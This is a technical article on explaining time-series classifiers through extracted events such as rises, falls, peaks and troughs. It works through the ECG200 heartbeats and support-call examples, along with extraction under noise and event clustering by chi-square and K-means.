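# Explaining time-series classifiers with rises, falls, peaks and troughs

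## What an event description of a time series is for

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the voltage of a heart over one beat or the noise of a running engine. Time-series classification gives each sequence one label from a fixed set. Neural networks do this well, but nobody can tell from the trained network why it gave a particular label. An event description is one way to explain the label. It lists the rises, falls, peaks and troughs in the series, records each with a few numbers (when it starts, how long it lasts, how steep it is), and relates the classifier's output to those events.

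### One heartbeat, two labels

Much of the work on this subject uses ECG200, a small public dataset of 200 series. Each series records a heart's electrical activity during one beat as 96 successive measurements. The labels are "normal" for 133 series and "myocardial infarction" (heart attack) for the other 67. The real time between measurements is unknown, according to RDocumentation's *ecg200*, a manual page for the R programming language. A cardiologist therefore cannot convert "step 70", the seventieth measurement, to milliseconds.

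ECG200 is univariate, so each step holds a single number. A multivariate series has several channels, such as a hospital recording from many electrodes at once. *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification*, a review by Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022), defines classification as training a function that takes a series and returns a probability for each class. For one heartbeat, the output might be 0.9 for normal and 0.1 for infarction. The function is a black box when the reasons for its outputs are not directly accessible. Most methods in this literature treat it strictly as a black box, only feeding it series and reading its outputs.

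Two networks usually serve as the black box. Wang, Yan and Oates (2016) proposed the fully convolutional network (FCN) in *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks*. Its three layers of learned filters slide along the trace and respond to short patterns. The network then averages each filter's response over the whole trace and turns the averages into class probabilities. Karim, Majumdar and colleagues (2017) added a second branch, a long short-term memory network (LSTM, a network with an internal memory), in *LSTM Fully Convolutional Networks for Time Series Classification*. The combined network, called the LSTM-FCN, joins the outputs of the two branches before the final layer.

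In *A global model-agnostic rule-based XAI method based on Parameterized Event Primitives*, Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio (2024) trained the two networks 100 times each on random splits of the heartbeat dataset ECG200. The networks' average test accuracies were 87% and 86%, while calling every beat normal would score about 67%. An explanation of such a network has to account for its mistakes as well as its successes, so it can differ from a correct account of heart attacks.

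### Explaining a model after training

Some models, such as small decision trees, can be understood directly. Others need post-hoc explanation, which describes a trained model's behaviour without changing the model. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why the model labelled a patient's heartbeat "infarction". A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a class or a whole dataset, such as how it generally separates infarctions from normal beats. Model-agnostic methods work for any classifier.

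Event explanations reach both goals through a surrogate, a simple, readable model trained to reproduce the black box's outputs. To build a global surrogate, one runs a set of heartbeats through the network and fits a decision tree to the network's labels instead of the true ones. If the network misclassifies a normal beat as an infarction, a good surrogate does too. Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's.

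The local version follows LIME, a general explanation method summarised in Mekonnen's *Explaining Time Series Classifiers Through Post-Hoc XAI Methods Capturing Temporal Dependencies* (2025). LIME makes many altered copies of a single input, runs the black box on each, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the importance scores.

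Both versions require someone to choose the surrogate's inputs. A tree over the 96 raw measurements would produce conditions like "measurement 27 is above 0.4", which are simple but almost useless to a reader.

### What a heatmap leaves out

The most common way to explain a time-series classifier's prediction is to score each time step. *TimeSliver* (2026) calls this temporal attribution and defines it as giving each time point a positive score if it pushes the prediction toward the predicted class and a negative score if it pushes the prediction away. Colouring the curve by these scores produces a heatmap.

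For the FCN the arithmetic is short. Let S_k(t) be the response of filter k at step t in the last filter layer, and w_k the weight of that filter for the class in question. The class score that enters the final probability calculation is then

score = Σ_k w_k Σ_t S_k(t) = Σ_t M(t), where M(t) = Σ_k w_k S_k(t).

Wang and colleagues plot the class activation map, M(t), which splits the class score exactly into one share per time step. Each share depends on measurements from a window of 14 steps, because the network stacks filters 8, 5 and 3 steps wide. When they applied the map to artificial series with three simple shapes, they reported that one class depended mostly on the region "where the sharp drop occurs". The map showed which region mattered, but people described it as a "sharp drop" by looking at the curve.

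Showing only where the evidence lies is harmless when anyone can recognise the shape there. But suppose the heatmap of an infarction beat is bright from step 20 to step 30. The bright band could mean that the signal is falling there, sitting low, falling more slowly than in a healthy beat, or missing a small peak that normal beats have. Heatmaps usually lie on top of the trace, so a reader can see the shape, but the colour doesn't show which property of the shape affected the classification. The reader's guess is also hard to apply to the next patient, whose fall begins at step 26.

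Scoring steps separately has another weakness, because a rise is a relation between neighbouring values, not a property of any single step. One remedy is to score longer segments. Mekonnen shows LIME and SHAP (a second standard scoring method) applied both ways to a normal ECG200 beat, and notes that the segment version can give different explanations for different segment widths. Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues (2026) object more generally in *L2GTX* that knowing a segment is important does not explain what behaviour inside it drives the decision.

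For the same case, the decision tree that Mekonnen and colleagues fitted to an FCN's labels on ECG200 uses events, including a gentle fall from step 23 to step 29, inside the band of the imagined heatmap, and a steep rise from step 70 to step 71. One of its rules labels a beat as an infarction if it has at most 12 of the steep rises and at most 3 of the gentle falls. Another labels a beat as normal if it has 13 or more of the steep rises.

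This is much more informative than "steps 20 to 30 matter", because it gives a direction, a length and a steepness that anyone can check against another beat. Thirteen rises cannot all take place between steps 70 and 71, but each event in the tree stands for an event cluster, a group of similar events, and the rule describes only the cluster's centre. Thirteen separate rises need at least 25 steps, over a quarter of the trace, because something other than a rise has to come between them. So the rule seems to be about how jagged a long stretch of the beat is, and a reader who takes its wording literally will look for the wrong thing.

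### From readable learning to explanation

Describing time series by their events predates the neural networks it is now used to explain. In *Learning Comprehensible Descriptions of Multivariate Time Series*, Kadous (1999) wanted classifiers for speech, gestures and heart traces whose rules a person could read. Researchers usually flattened each series into a table of features using domain-specific tricks, and Kadous objected that the resulting descriptions were often unreadable. Kadous instead proposed event primitives, each of which combines a type of event and its parameters with a procedure for finding it in a series.

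Kadous developed this with Claude Sammut at the University of New South Wales, under the name "metafeatures". Their paper *Constructive Induction for Classifying Time Series* (2004) illustrates it with an invented software company that wants to know which support calls leave customers angry. The company cuts each call into 30-second segments and marks each as loud or quiet. The only type of event is a run of loud segments, recorded as (start, duration). A call with the events (3, 1), (6, 1) and (9, 4) has two brief outbursts and then a long one. From six calls the system learns one rule: the customer is angry if a loud run starts between segments 9 and 12 and lasts 3 or 4 segments, and happy otherwise.

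Kadous and Sammut (2005), in *Classification of Multivariate Time Series and Structured Data Using Constructive Induction*, name comprehensibility as the most important of their informal goals. They argue that their method achieves it because the user picks the event types, which are often the concepts people already use when they classify such things themselves. In their sign-language example, an upward motion early on and a forward movement later, without a closed hand, means "thank". It is plausible that people classify gestures this way, but less obvious that they classify engine noise this way.

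In the 2004 paper, Kadous and Sammut also warn that the printed description only approximates the concept the classifier applies to new series. The printed ranges ("between 9 and 12") span the training events, but the classifier assigns a new event to the nearest cluster centre.

In 2023 a group in Dublin, later in Dublin and Cork, adapted the method to explain a neural network. *Explaining Deep Learning Time Series Classification Models* (Mekonnen, Dondio and Longo, 2023) extracts the same kinds of events but trains the decision tree on the predictions of an LSTM. *Interpreting Black-Box Time Series Classifiers using Parameterised Event Primitives* (Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio, 2024) presents a local version, which assigns importance scores to the events of a single series, and *LOMATCE* (Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio, 2025) gives the full method. *L2GTX* (March 2026) combines these single-series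 explanations into a summary for each class.

An event description has to meet a higher standard when it is used to explain a separate classifier rather than to classify. Kadous's rules were nearly the classifier itself, so anyone who understood the rule understood the decision. The Dublin tree explains a network that makes its decisions without using the tree.

### The datasets

The same six datasets recur in these experiments. All are univariate and come from the UCR archive, a public collection of time series for testing classifiers.

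- ECG200 has the heartbeats described above, with 96 steps and two classes.
- GunPoint records the hand movements of two actors who either draw a gun or only point, with 150 steps and two classes.
- FordA contains engine noise from normal operating conditions, with 500 steps and two classes for the presence or absence of a fault symptom.
- FordB poses the same problem, again with 500 steps and two classes, but its recordings come from a noisier environment.
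- Coffee holds spectrographic measurements of Arabica and Robusta beans, with 286 steps and two classes; its horizontal axis is a position in a spectrum, so "time" is a courtesy title.
- Cylinder-bell-funnel (CBF) is artificial, with 128 steps and three classes: a plateau, a gradual climb that ends in a sharp drop, and a sharp rise followed by a gradual descent.

CBF's classes are defined by rises, falls and plateaus, which are nearly the same terms an event description uses. Doing well on CBF is therefore weak evidence that event descriptions would work on data from engines or hearts.

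### Two questions for the user

An event description can be judged by whether a person can apply it. A supervisor with a stopwatch could apply the loud-run rule to a new call. To apply the heartbeat rule, a reader has to find every small rise in the trace, decide which ones belong to the cluster around step 70, and count to 13. The rule's familiar words don't guarantee that readers can use it, and only a trial with readers can settle whether they can.

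A description can match a classifier's labels with high fidelity even if the classifier does not depend on the features it names, because the features of a heartbeat tend to occur together. For example, if infarction beats have fewer gentle falls around step 25 and also sit lower around step 50, a tree built on falls can closely match the labels of a network that responds only to the low stretch. The times in a description can mislead in the same way. An FCN averages over the whole trace and so discards most of the information about where a filter responded, which means that "at step 70" may record only where such rises tend to occur in heartbeats, and nothing that the network uses. Position can matter directly in the LSTM-FCN as Karim and colleagues designed it, because the LSTM branch receives each measurement as a separate variable. Finding out whether a classifier depends on a fall requires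 flattening the fall, leaving the rest of the beat unchanged, and checking whether the output changes.

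## Defining the events and extracting them from noisy data

Before anyone can flatten a fall in a heartbeat or count its small rises, two people looking at the same trace have to find the same falls and rises. Kadous and Sammut make this possible by building the search procedure into the definition of an event primitive. A primitive has a tuple of parameters (p₁, …, p_k), whose possible values form the parameter space P, and an extraction function

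f : S → 𝒫(P).

Here S is the set of all possible series and 𝒫(P) is the collection of all subsets of P. The function takes one series and returns a possibly empty set of points in P, each of which is one event.

In Kadous and Sammut's support-call example, a simplified extraction function looks for an unbroken run of loud segments with a quiet segment on either side, and returns the run's start and duration. But the runs that mark the three angry calls all last until the call ends, so no quiet segment follows them, and the function as written would miss the events that decide the class. Their table does list those runs, so their program must treat the end of a call as the end of a run. Anyone who writes an extraction function has to decide how to handle events that reach the edge of the series.

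### Choosing what to record

Kadous and Sammut compare two ways to record a rise: (start time, end time, start value, end value) and (mid-time, duration, average value, slope). Suppose a series passes through 0.0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 at steps 1 to 4. The first form gives (1, 4, 0.0, 0.9) and the second gives (2.5, 3, 0.4, 0.3). Converting between the two is easy, at least when the rise is nearly straight. Kadous and Sammut prefer the second form and offer five criteria for choosing parameters.

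- Parameters should be robust to noise. If a faulty sensor adds 0.3 to the last reading, the end value moves by 0.3 but the average value by only 0.075.
- A small shift in time should produce a small shift in the parameters. A rise that comes slightly late then lands near the others in parameter space, where a clustering step can group them.
- No parameter should repeat what the others already give. Start, end and duration together are redundant, because any two of them determine the third.
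- The parameters should capture what matters about the event. In Australian sign language, the speed of a downward movement separates shutting a window from slamming it, so slope has to be there. The variance of the signal may only reflect the measuring equipment.
- The parameters should match how a person would describe the event. Someone watching a hand move would probably mention where it moved, how fast, for how long, and how the movement related in time to others.

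None of Kadous and Sammut's general-purpose event types records an event's relation to other events. Readability and robustness can also conflict, because a person would point to an event's start and end on a chart, but its mid-time and average value hold up better under noise.

### Two sets of parameters

The Dublin group kept the idea but changed the parameters to those in the right-hand column. Mekonnen and colleagues used these values in 2024, and L2GTX used them again in 2026.

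| Event type | Kadous and Sammut | Mekonnen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rise, fall | mid-time, average value, fitted slope, duration | start time, duration, average slope |
| Plateau | mid-time, average value, duration | none |
| Peak, trough | time, value | time, value |

Without the average value, a rise from −1 to 0 and a rise from 0 to 1 become the same event if they start together and last equally long. The bend of the curve is also lost. The values 0.0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 speed up as they climb and 0.0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 slow down, yet both give (1, 3, 0.3) in the newer set. In the older set, their average values differ, at 0.4 and 0.5.

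The two slopes are also different quantities. Kadous and Sammut fit a straight line to all the points in the rise. The average of the one-step changes is (last value − first value) / duration, because the values in between cancel, so it relies on just the two end values that Kadous and Sammut wanted to avoid. If every reading carries independent noise and the ends of the rise are fixed, the average slope has (d+1)(d+2)/(6d) times the variance of the fitted slope for a rise of d steps. This ratio is 1.1 for three steps and 5.5 for thirty, so fitting a line hardly helps with short events but more than halves the typical error on a thirty-step rise.

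Some wording in the 2024 paper could mislead someone rebuilding the method. The paper describes a rise as lasting until "the gradient stops increasing", which taken literally would end the rise at its steepest point. The phrase probably means until the gradient stops being positive. The paper also labels the third number in its heartbeat rules an "average value", but the definition and the negative sign on the falls both show that it is a slope. A diagram of the method lists "flat" among the extracted events, although the implementation has only four types: rises, falls, peaks and troughs.

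The lack of a plateau event matters for the cylinder-bell-funnel dataset, where one of the three classes is a plateau. Plateaus are harder to extract than rises because two noisy readings are almost never equal, so whoever defines the event has to choose how much change still counts as flat.

### Extraction, step by step

A procedure that fits the newer definitions has five steps. Let y_t be the value at step t.

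1. Subtract each value from the next one.
2. Mark each of these changes as up, down or level.
3. Join neighbouring changes with the same mark into runs.
4. For each upward run from step a to step b, record a rise (a, b − a, (y_b − y_a)/(b − a)). Record each downward run as a fall in the same way.
5. Where an upward run meets a downward one, record a peak (time, value). Where a downward run meets an upward one, record a trough.

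Take the ten values 0.0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.15, 0.6. The changes are +0.2, +0.3, +0.4, −0.1, −0.4, −0.3, +0.1, −0.05 and +0.45. They form five runs with four turning points between them, which makes nine events:

| Event | Where | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | steps 1 to 4 | (1, 3, 0.30) |
| Fall | steps 4 to 7 | (4, 3, −0.27) |
| Rise | steps 7 to 8 | (7, 1, 0.10) |
| Fall | steps 8 to 9 | (8, 1, −0.05) |
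| Rise | steps 9 to 10 | (9, 1, 0.45) |
| Peak | step 4 | (4, 0.9) |
| Trough | step 7 | (7, 0.1) |
| Peak | step 8 | (8, 0.2) |
| Trough | step 9 | (9, 0.15) |

Most people would see a rise, a fall and another rise. The extraction finds the same pattern if it ignores reversals smaller than 0.1. Ignoring the fall of 0.05 joins the rises on either side of it into one event, (7, 3, 0.17), and removes the peak at step 8 and the trough at step 9, which leaves five events.

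Event definitions need a rule for equal neighbouring values. Proma and Rosen (2026), in *How to Simplify a Line Chart*, define a trough as a value strictly below both neighbours, so the sequence 5, 3, 3, 5 has no trough. *Top-k contrast order-preserving pattern mining* (2023) requires a strict difference on only one side, so the same sequence has two troughs, and 1, 2, 2, 3 has one even though it never falls. Ties are rare in precise recordings, but the local explanation method LOMATCE creates them by design. According to Mekonnen and colleagues, some of its altered copies replace a stretch of the series with zeros or a mean, and the extractor has to process that constant stretch.

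### Segments and overlaps

The method Mekonnen and colleagues published in 2024 segments a series by cutting it wherever it turns, although they named the avoidance of segmentation as its core strength. *Top-k contrast order-preserving pattern mining* uses the same local extremes and describes them as the "natural segmentation points" of trends. The method's advantage is only that the boundaries come from the data, so nobody has to choose a segment width. A builder who ignores reversals below some size must still choose that size, and the explanation depends on it much as a segment-based heatmap depends on its segment width.

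The boundaries can also be fragile. If the ninth value in the example changes from 0.15 to 0.21, the series rises from step 7 to step 10, and nine events become five even though no threshold is applied. This breaks the spirit of Kadous and Sammut's second criterion, because whole events appear and vanish, although an event's parameters may change smoothly with the data.

The four event types also overlap. Every peak sits where a rise ends and a fall begins, so the trend events already fix the times of all the peaks and troughs. Given the value at step 1, they also fix the heights. For example, the first rise lasts three steps at 0.3 per step, which puts the peak at 0.9. A series with k turning points has k + 1 runs and 2k + 1 events, but the k extrema add only one new number, the overall height of the curve.

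A peak has a rise before it and a fall after it, so recording all three events is redundant. This is harmless in a description, but in an explanation a surrogate model may attribute the classifier's output to any of the three, with little in the data to separate them.

### How many events noise produces

Suppose a series contains nothing but noise, with each value independent of the others. Any three neighbouring values are equally likely to fall in each of their six possible orders. In four of the six, the middle value is the highest or the lowest, so an interior point is a turning point with probability 2/3. A series of n values has n − 2 interior points. *Order patterns, their variation and change points in financial time series* (2019) uses this argument to derive the expected number of turning points:

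2(n − 2)/3.

Pure noise as long as an ECG200 heartbeat, which has 96 steps, would contain about 63 peaks and troughs on average, or about 126 events once the rises and falls between them are counted. At the 500 steps of an engine recording, it would contain 332 peaks and troughs and about 665 events in total.

The number of turning points varies little from one noise series to the next. *Evidence for chaotic behaviour in pulsar spin-down rates* (2012) sets out the variance calculation from a statistics textbook by Kendall and Stuart. Neighbouring points do not turn independently, so the calculation includes the chance that two adjacent points both turn (10 of 24 orderings) and the chance that two points with one between them both turn (54 of 120). The variance for a series of n steps is (16n − 29)/90, which gives a standard deviation of about 4 turning points for 96 steps and 9 for 500.

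The formula is a benchmark, and real recordings can depart from it. Bandt (2022), in *Statistics and modelling of order patterns in univariate time series*, traces the figure of 2/3 to the French statistician Bienaymé in 1876 and notes that the statistics are exact only for white noise, in which successive values are independent. In a symmetric random walk, where each value is the previous one plus a random change, the share of turning points is 1/2. Tarnopolski (2019), in *Analytical representation of Gaussian processes in the A-T plane*, reports that the share is 0 for a series that only rises or only falls and approaches 1 for one that strictly alternates. A builder can compare the number of turning points in a dataset with the benchmark. A count far below it shows that neighbouring values move together, but not that every remaining event is meaningful.

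Noise can create many false turning points even when the signal has a real trend. Suppose a signal climbs from 0 to 1 over 50 steps, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each reading. The climb adds only 0.02 per step, while the noise typically changes by about 0.14 between neighbouring readings. The extractor will find about 33 turning points in what a person would call a single rise.

The printed heartbeat rule counts rises "from time 70 to 71". In pure noise, an average run lasts about one and a half steps, and a 96-step series contains about 32 rises. Noise therefore tends to produce clusters of many one-step rises, though a jagged heartbeat could produce them too. The only preprocessing that Mekonnen and colleagues report is standardisation, which shifts and rescales the values without moving any turning point.

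### Removing small events

Kadous and Sammut included noise settings in their definitions of rises and falls. There are several ways to do this, and each can remove something that a classifier uses.

Smoothing replaces each value with a summary of the values around it. In the worked series, a three-step moving average removes the small reversal at steps 8 and 9, but it also lowers the peak from 0.9 to 0.73 and moves the trough from step 7 to step 8. Smoothing distorts narrow spikes most. A three-step average cuts a one-step spike to a third of its height, and a three-step median removes it entirely.

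A moving average removes few events from pure noise. When the window slides forward by one step, the average changes by the value that enters minus the value that leaves, divided by the window's width. The next change involves two different values, so the two changes are equally likely to have the same sign or opposite signs. Half of the interior points are therefore still turning points, however wide the window. A 96-step noise series smoothed with a five-step window has about 45 turning points. A wider window makes the wiggles smaller but no less frequent, so the builder also needs to set a minimum event size. A Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of two steps, which gives nearby values more weight than distant ones, leaves only about 18 turning points.

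Proma and Rosen compared 19 smoothing and simplification methods on 80 real datasets, using computed measures of how well each method preserved features such as slope and extrema. They weighed preservation against how much simpler the chart became, and the Gaussian filter most often earned an A on all 21 measures. Three of those measures score the preservation of noise and roughness, so a top grade doesn't show that a method removes noise well. Results for peaks and spikes depended heavily on the data, even for otherwise consistent methods. Most methods earned an A for preserving spikes in a temperature record where they were prominent, but none did on a mostly smooth unemployment series.

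A minimum size or duration acts on the events directly, and its effect depends on whether the extractor merges runs first. In the worked series, dropping every run shorter than two steps deletes the last rise, which is the steepest change in the series. If the extractor first merges the runs around the small reversal, that rise survives as part of a longer one. A size threshold also has to be large compared with the noise. If it equals the noise's standard deviation, nearly half of the one-step jumps in pure noise still exceed it. A higher threshold removes more of these jumps, but it also removes small, real bumps, and in engine recordings a faint ripple might be the fault symptom.

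Persistence is a more careful version of the size rule. If water rises slowly over the curve, each trough starts a pool, and when two pools meet at a peak, the one with the higher bottom merges into the other. The persistence of the merged pool is the height of that peak minus the height of the pool's bottom. In the worked series, the pool at step 9 merges into its neighbour at the step 8 peak, giving it a persistence of 0.05. The pool at step 7 lasts until the water reaches the step 4 peak, giving it a persistence of 0.8. Any threshold between these two numbers gives the five events found earlier. Proma and Rosen tested a method of this kind, called TopoLines, and found that its performance varied strongly between datasets on 15 of the 21 measures.

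*Extremal Event Graphs* (2022) also treats the time of an extremum as uncertain. It gives each peak or trough an interval that must still contain an extremum after a disturbance of a given size. The interval grows with the disturbance. In the worked series, an error slightly above 0.05 in each reading can move the main peak from step 4 to step 5, so an explanation that places the peak "at step 4" is more precise than data with errors of that size allow.

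The other approach is to fit straight lines. Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification*, compared four algorithms that keep some of the original points and join them with straight segments:

- Ramer–Douglas–Peucker starts with a line from the first point to the last. It finds the point farthest from the line, splits the series there if the distance exceeds a threshold, and repeats on both parts.
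- Visvalingam–Whyatt looks at the triangle formed by each point and its two neighbours. It removes the point with the smallest triangle until all the remaining triangles exceed a threshold.
- Bottom-Up starts with many tiny segments and keeps merging the neighbouring pair that adds the least error.
- Optimal Simplification minimises the squared error plus a fixed charge for every segment. It finds the best answer for that charge, but its running time grows with the cube of the series length.

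With a threshold of 0.3, Ramer–Douglas–Peucker keeps steps 1, 4, 7 and 10 of the worked series, which gives the familiar rise, fall and rise. With a threshold of 0.2, it also keeps step 9, which splits the last rise into a very gentle part and a steep one. Turning points cannot mark a boundary like this, where the slope changes but the direction doesn't. The drawback is that the method removes detail smaller than the threshold, including spikes and ripples.

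Marti-Perez and colleagues checked whether a simplification had deleted something the classifier needed by giving the simplified series to the trained network and seeing whether it kept its label. For ECG200, keeping 95% of the labels took an average of 12 segments with Optimal Simplification and 17 with Ramer–Douglas–Peucker. For cylinder-bell-funnel, it took 35 and 23 respectively, although four or five segments are enough to draw the noiseless shapes. The network may use detail that looks like noise to a person, or clean straight lines may be so unlike its training data that its output becomes unreliable. This check can't distinguish between the two explanations, but it does show that a simple list of events may leave out something that affects the label.

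How well a simplification algorithm scores depends heavily on the test. Proma and Rosen measured many visual features and gave Ramer–Douglas–Peucker only D and F grades. Marti-Perez and colleagues measured only whether the label stayed the same after simplification, and found that Ramer–Douglas–Peucker came close behind Optimal Simplification. This second test is closer to the purpose of explaining a classifier.

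### What the four event types leave out

Even a perfect extraction doesn't directly record some properties of a series. For example, two faults might each produce a pair of narrow spikes on a flat baseline, 10 steps apart for one fault and 20 for the other, with the pair starting anywhere. Both faults produce the same kinds of events, and no event records the gap. The gap can be calculated from the times of the spikes, but it is mostly lost once the method replaces the individual events with counts of early, middle and late spikes.

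Periodicity has a similar problem. Proma and Rosen define it by a single number, the strongest repeating frequency in the series. With events, a vibration that repeats every 20 steps over 500 steps becomes about 25 peaks, 25 troughs and the 50 or so trends between them. The number of peaks preserves some of the frequency information, but a reader has to recognise "vibrates every 20 steps" in a list of about a hundred events.

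In the newer parameter set, only peaks and troughs have a height, so the signal's level is only partly recorded. A long stretch where the signal stays low has a recorded height only if it contains small wiggles. Smoothing may remove those wiggles, and then the stretch's level is not recorded at all.

Other ways of describing time series fill some of these gaps. A shapelet is a short piece of curve, and a classifier can use a series' distances from several shapelets as features. Shapelets keep bends and unusual shapes that have no simple name, but the reader has to look at each one and decide what matters about it. Bergami, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explainable Sequential Learning*, also object that shapelets don't relate trends in one channel to trends in another. Their system labels trends in each channel and links them with clauses such as "response", in which one event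 leads to a later one. It also has labels for high volatility, which might describe a jagged heartbeat better than a count of 13 small rises.

Medical researchers have long used temporal abstractions, which turn measurements into states such as "high" or "increasing" that hold over an interval. *Multivariate Time Series Classification with Temporal Abstractions* (Batal, Sacchi and colleagues, 2009) uses high, normal and low for values, and increasing, steady and decreasing for trends. To find the trends, it extends a straight segment until its error passes a threshold, then labels the segment by its slope. Patterns combine these states across variables, as in "an increase in X before a decrease in Y".

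A standard logic of time intervals has 13 relations, but Batal and colleagues kept only "before" and "overlaps". Most of the others require two endpoints to coincide exactly, which rarely happens when the boundaries are noisy. The resulting patterns capture order and level but lose some detail, because "increasing" doesn't specify an exact slope and "before" doesn't specify an exact delay.

Signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about a signal over time, can directly express limits on level and time. *Interpretable Classification of Time-Series Data using Efficient Enumerative Techniques* (2019) gives formulas such as G_[0,τ](x < π), meaning that the signal x stays below π from time 0 to time τ. A formula's robustness measures how far the signal is from the boundary between true and false. In the worked series, the statement "always below 0.5 from step 6 to step 9" has a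 robustness of 0.1, because the highest value there is 0.4. Errors smaller than 0.1 can't make it false, whereas an error of 0.06 in one reading removed four of the nine events. But a formula about values doesn't describe slopes unless someone first computes the slope as a second signal.

Kadous and Sammut's definition allows events beyond the four types. Their extraction function receives all channels of a series together, so it could search for a peak in one channel followed by a trough in another and record the time and the delay. They say that a new event type usually takes fewer than 200 lines of code. The Dublin method has so far handled only univariate series, and Mekonnen and colleagues leave multivariate ones to future work. With either method, the builder has to suspect that a relation matters before writing code to find it.

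## Clustering the events and building the event table

Extraction gives every series its own list of events. One heartbeat may have 20 rises and the next 30, but a decision tree or a linear model needs the same columns for every series. The usual solution is to group similar events from all the series and give each group a column. Numbering the events doesn't work because a column for "the third rise" can mix different events. If one heartbeat begins with a blip of noise, its third rise corresponds to the second rise of another heartbeat.

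### From six calls to one test

Kadous and Sammut show the steps on their six support calls. Each of the 12 loud runs becomes a point whose coordinates are its start and its duration. They then choose three typical events: A at (3, 3), C at about (10, 3.33), and B, a short early run. They mark B on a plot without giving its coordinates, but (4, 1) fits how they sort the runs.

Each run belongs to the nearest of these three centres. The run (2, 2) in call 6, for example, is 1.4 from A and 2.2 from B, so it belongs to A. All the points nearer to A than to any other centre make up A's region, and a map of such regions is called a Voronoi diagram. For centres e₁, …, e_k in the parameter space P,

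R_i = {x ∈ P : e_i is the centre closest to x}.

The event table records whether each call has a run in each region:

| Call | Loud runs (start, duration) | A | B | C | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 3) | yes | no | no | happy |
| 2 | (3, 1), (6, 1), (9, 4) | no | yes | yes | angry |
| 3 | (2, 1), (5, 1), (12, 3) | no | yes | yes | angry |
| 4 | (4, 4) | yes | no | no | happy |
| 5 | (3, 3) | yes | no | no | happy |
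| 6 | (2, 2), (6, 1), (9, 3) | yes | yes | yes | angry |

The table that Kadous and Sammut printed in 2004 and again in 2005 has "yes" under both A and B for calls 1, 4 and 5. That must be a mistake, because each of these calls has only one run and a run can't lie in two regions. An online summary of Kadous's 1999 paper, which uses the same six series under different names, puts each single-run series in only one region, but it mistakenly omits the two earlier runs of the sixth series.

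The mistake doesn't affect column C, the one the tree uses. The tree, built by C4.5, a standard decision-tree program, needs only one test. It classifies a call as angry if the call has a run in region C, and as happy otherwise.

However, the correction makes column B identical to column C, which seems to be the only column that works in the printed table. A tree could just as well classify a customer as angry if there is a brief loud run around segment 4. The data can't separate this rule from the one based on column C, because both fit all six calls. But the two rules disagree about a new call whose only outburst is a long one near the end.

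### Choosing regions by class

Kadous and Sammut use the class labels to choose the centres. They look for regions where the mix of classes differs from the overall mix by more than chance would explain. They considered adding the class to each event as an extra coordinate, but decided against it because there is no obvious distance between classes.

Their default measure is the chi-square statistic, which compares the number of events of each class in each region with the number expected if region and class were unrelated:

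χ² = Σ (expected − observed)² / expected.

In the support calls, 3 of the 12 runs come from happy customers. Region A has four runs, so by chance about one would come from a happy customer and three from angry ones. Instead, three come from happy customers and one from an angry one, which contributes 5.33 to the sum. The five runs in B and the three in C all come from angry customers and contribute 1.67 and 1.00, for a total of 8.0. With three regions and two classes, chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 1.8% of the time. The smaller this probability, the better the set of regions.

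Finding the best set is hard because any subset of the observed events could serve as the centres. Twelve runs have only 4,096 subsets, but 100 events have more than 10³⁰. Kadous and Sammut therefore try random subsets and keep the best. The probability that at least one of n random subsets is in the top fraction k is

1 − (1 − k)ⁿ.

With n = 1,000 subsets, the probability of finding at least one in the top k = 1% is 0.999957. The 2004 experiments tried 10,000 subsets of up to ten events, which is almost as certain to find one in the top 0.1%. The formula covers only rank, not how much better the best subset would have been.

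The probability of 1.8% is useful for ranking sets of regions, but it isn't a reliable significance level. Nine of the 12 runs come from three angry calls, so they aren't independent observations. The best of 10,000 subsets will look unusual even if the labels are random. A builder can measure this effect by shuffling the labels between series and repeating the search.

Choosing regions by class can also make them hard to describe. B and C both contain only angry customers' runs, so merging them would leave χ² at 8.0 and lower the chance probability to about 0.5%. The merged region would therefore score better, even though it mixes brief early bursts with long late ones, which readers would not call one kind of event.

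To explain a network, a builder would use its predictions as the class labels. The builder shouldn't then measure fidelity on the series used to choose the regions, because the regions already fit those series' labels.

### K-means and the silhouette score

The Dublin group has grouped events without labels since its first paper, in which Mekonnen and colleagues used K-means. This algorithm divides points into K clusters as follows:

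1. Pick K starting centres at random.
2. Assign each event to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the events assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

K-means searches for centres that minimise the sum of squared distances from the events to their centres. Like Kadous and Sammut's search, it divides the parameter space into Voronoi regions, so the two methods differ only in where they put the centres.

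*Continuous-time multivariate analysis* (2023) notes that K-means may not reach the lowest possible sum of squares, and for the 12 loud runs the result depends on the starting centres. With K set to 3 and the averages of Kadous and Sammut's three groups as starting centres, K-means ends with six runs that start at segments 2 to 4 in one cluster, three short runs at segments 5 and 6 in another, and the three late runs in the third. The sum of squares is 17.5. If it starts from the runs (5, 1), (9, 3) and (12, 3) instead, it stops at once with nine early runs in one cluster, two late runs in another, and (12, 3) on its own. The sum is then 30.9, and no single yes-or-no column separates happy calls from angry ones. Builders usually run K-means from many random starts and keep the result with the lowest sum.

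K-means also needs a value for K. Mekonnen and colleagues set it separately for each event type with the silhouette score. For one event, let a be its average distance to the other events in its cluster, and b its average distance to the events in the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A silhouette value near 1 means an event sits well inside its own cluster, 0 means it lies between two clusters, and a negative value means it is closer to another cluster. The builder runs K-means for several values of K and keeps the K with the highest average silhouette.

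For the loud runs, the average is 0.61 with two clusters, 0.56 with three and 0.60 with four. The method would choose two clusters, early and late, by a margin of less than 0.01. The early cluster would contain both the happy customers' single outbursts and the angry customers' brief ones, so well-separated clusters aren't necessarily the ones that matter for classification.

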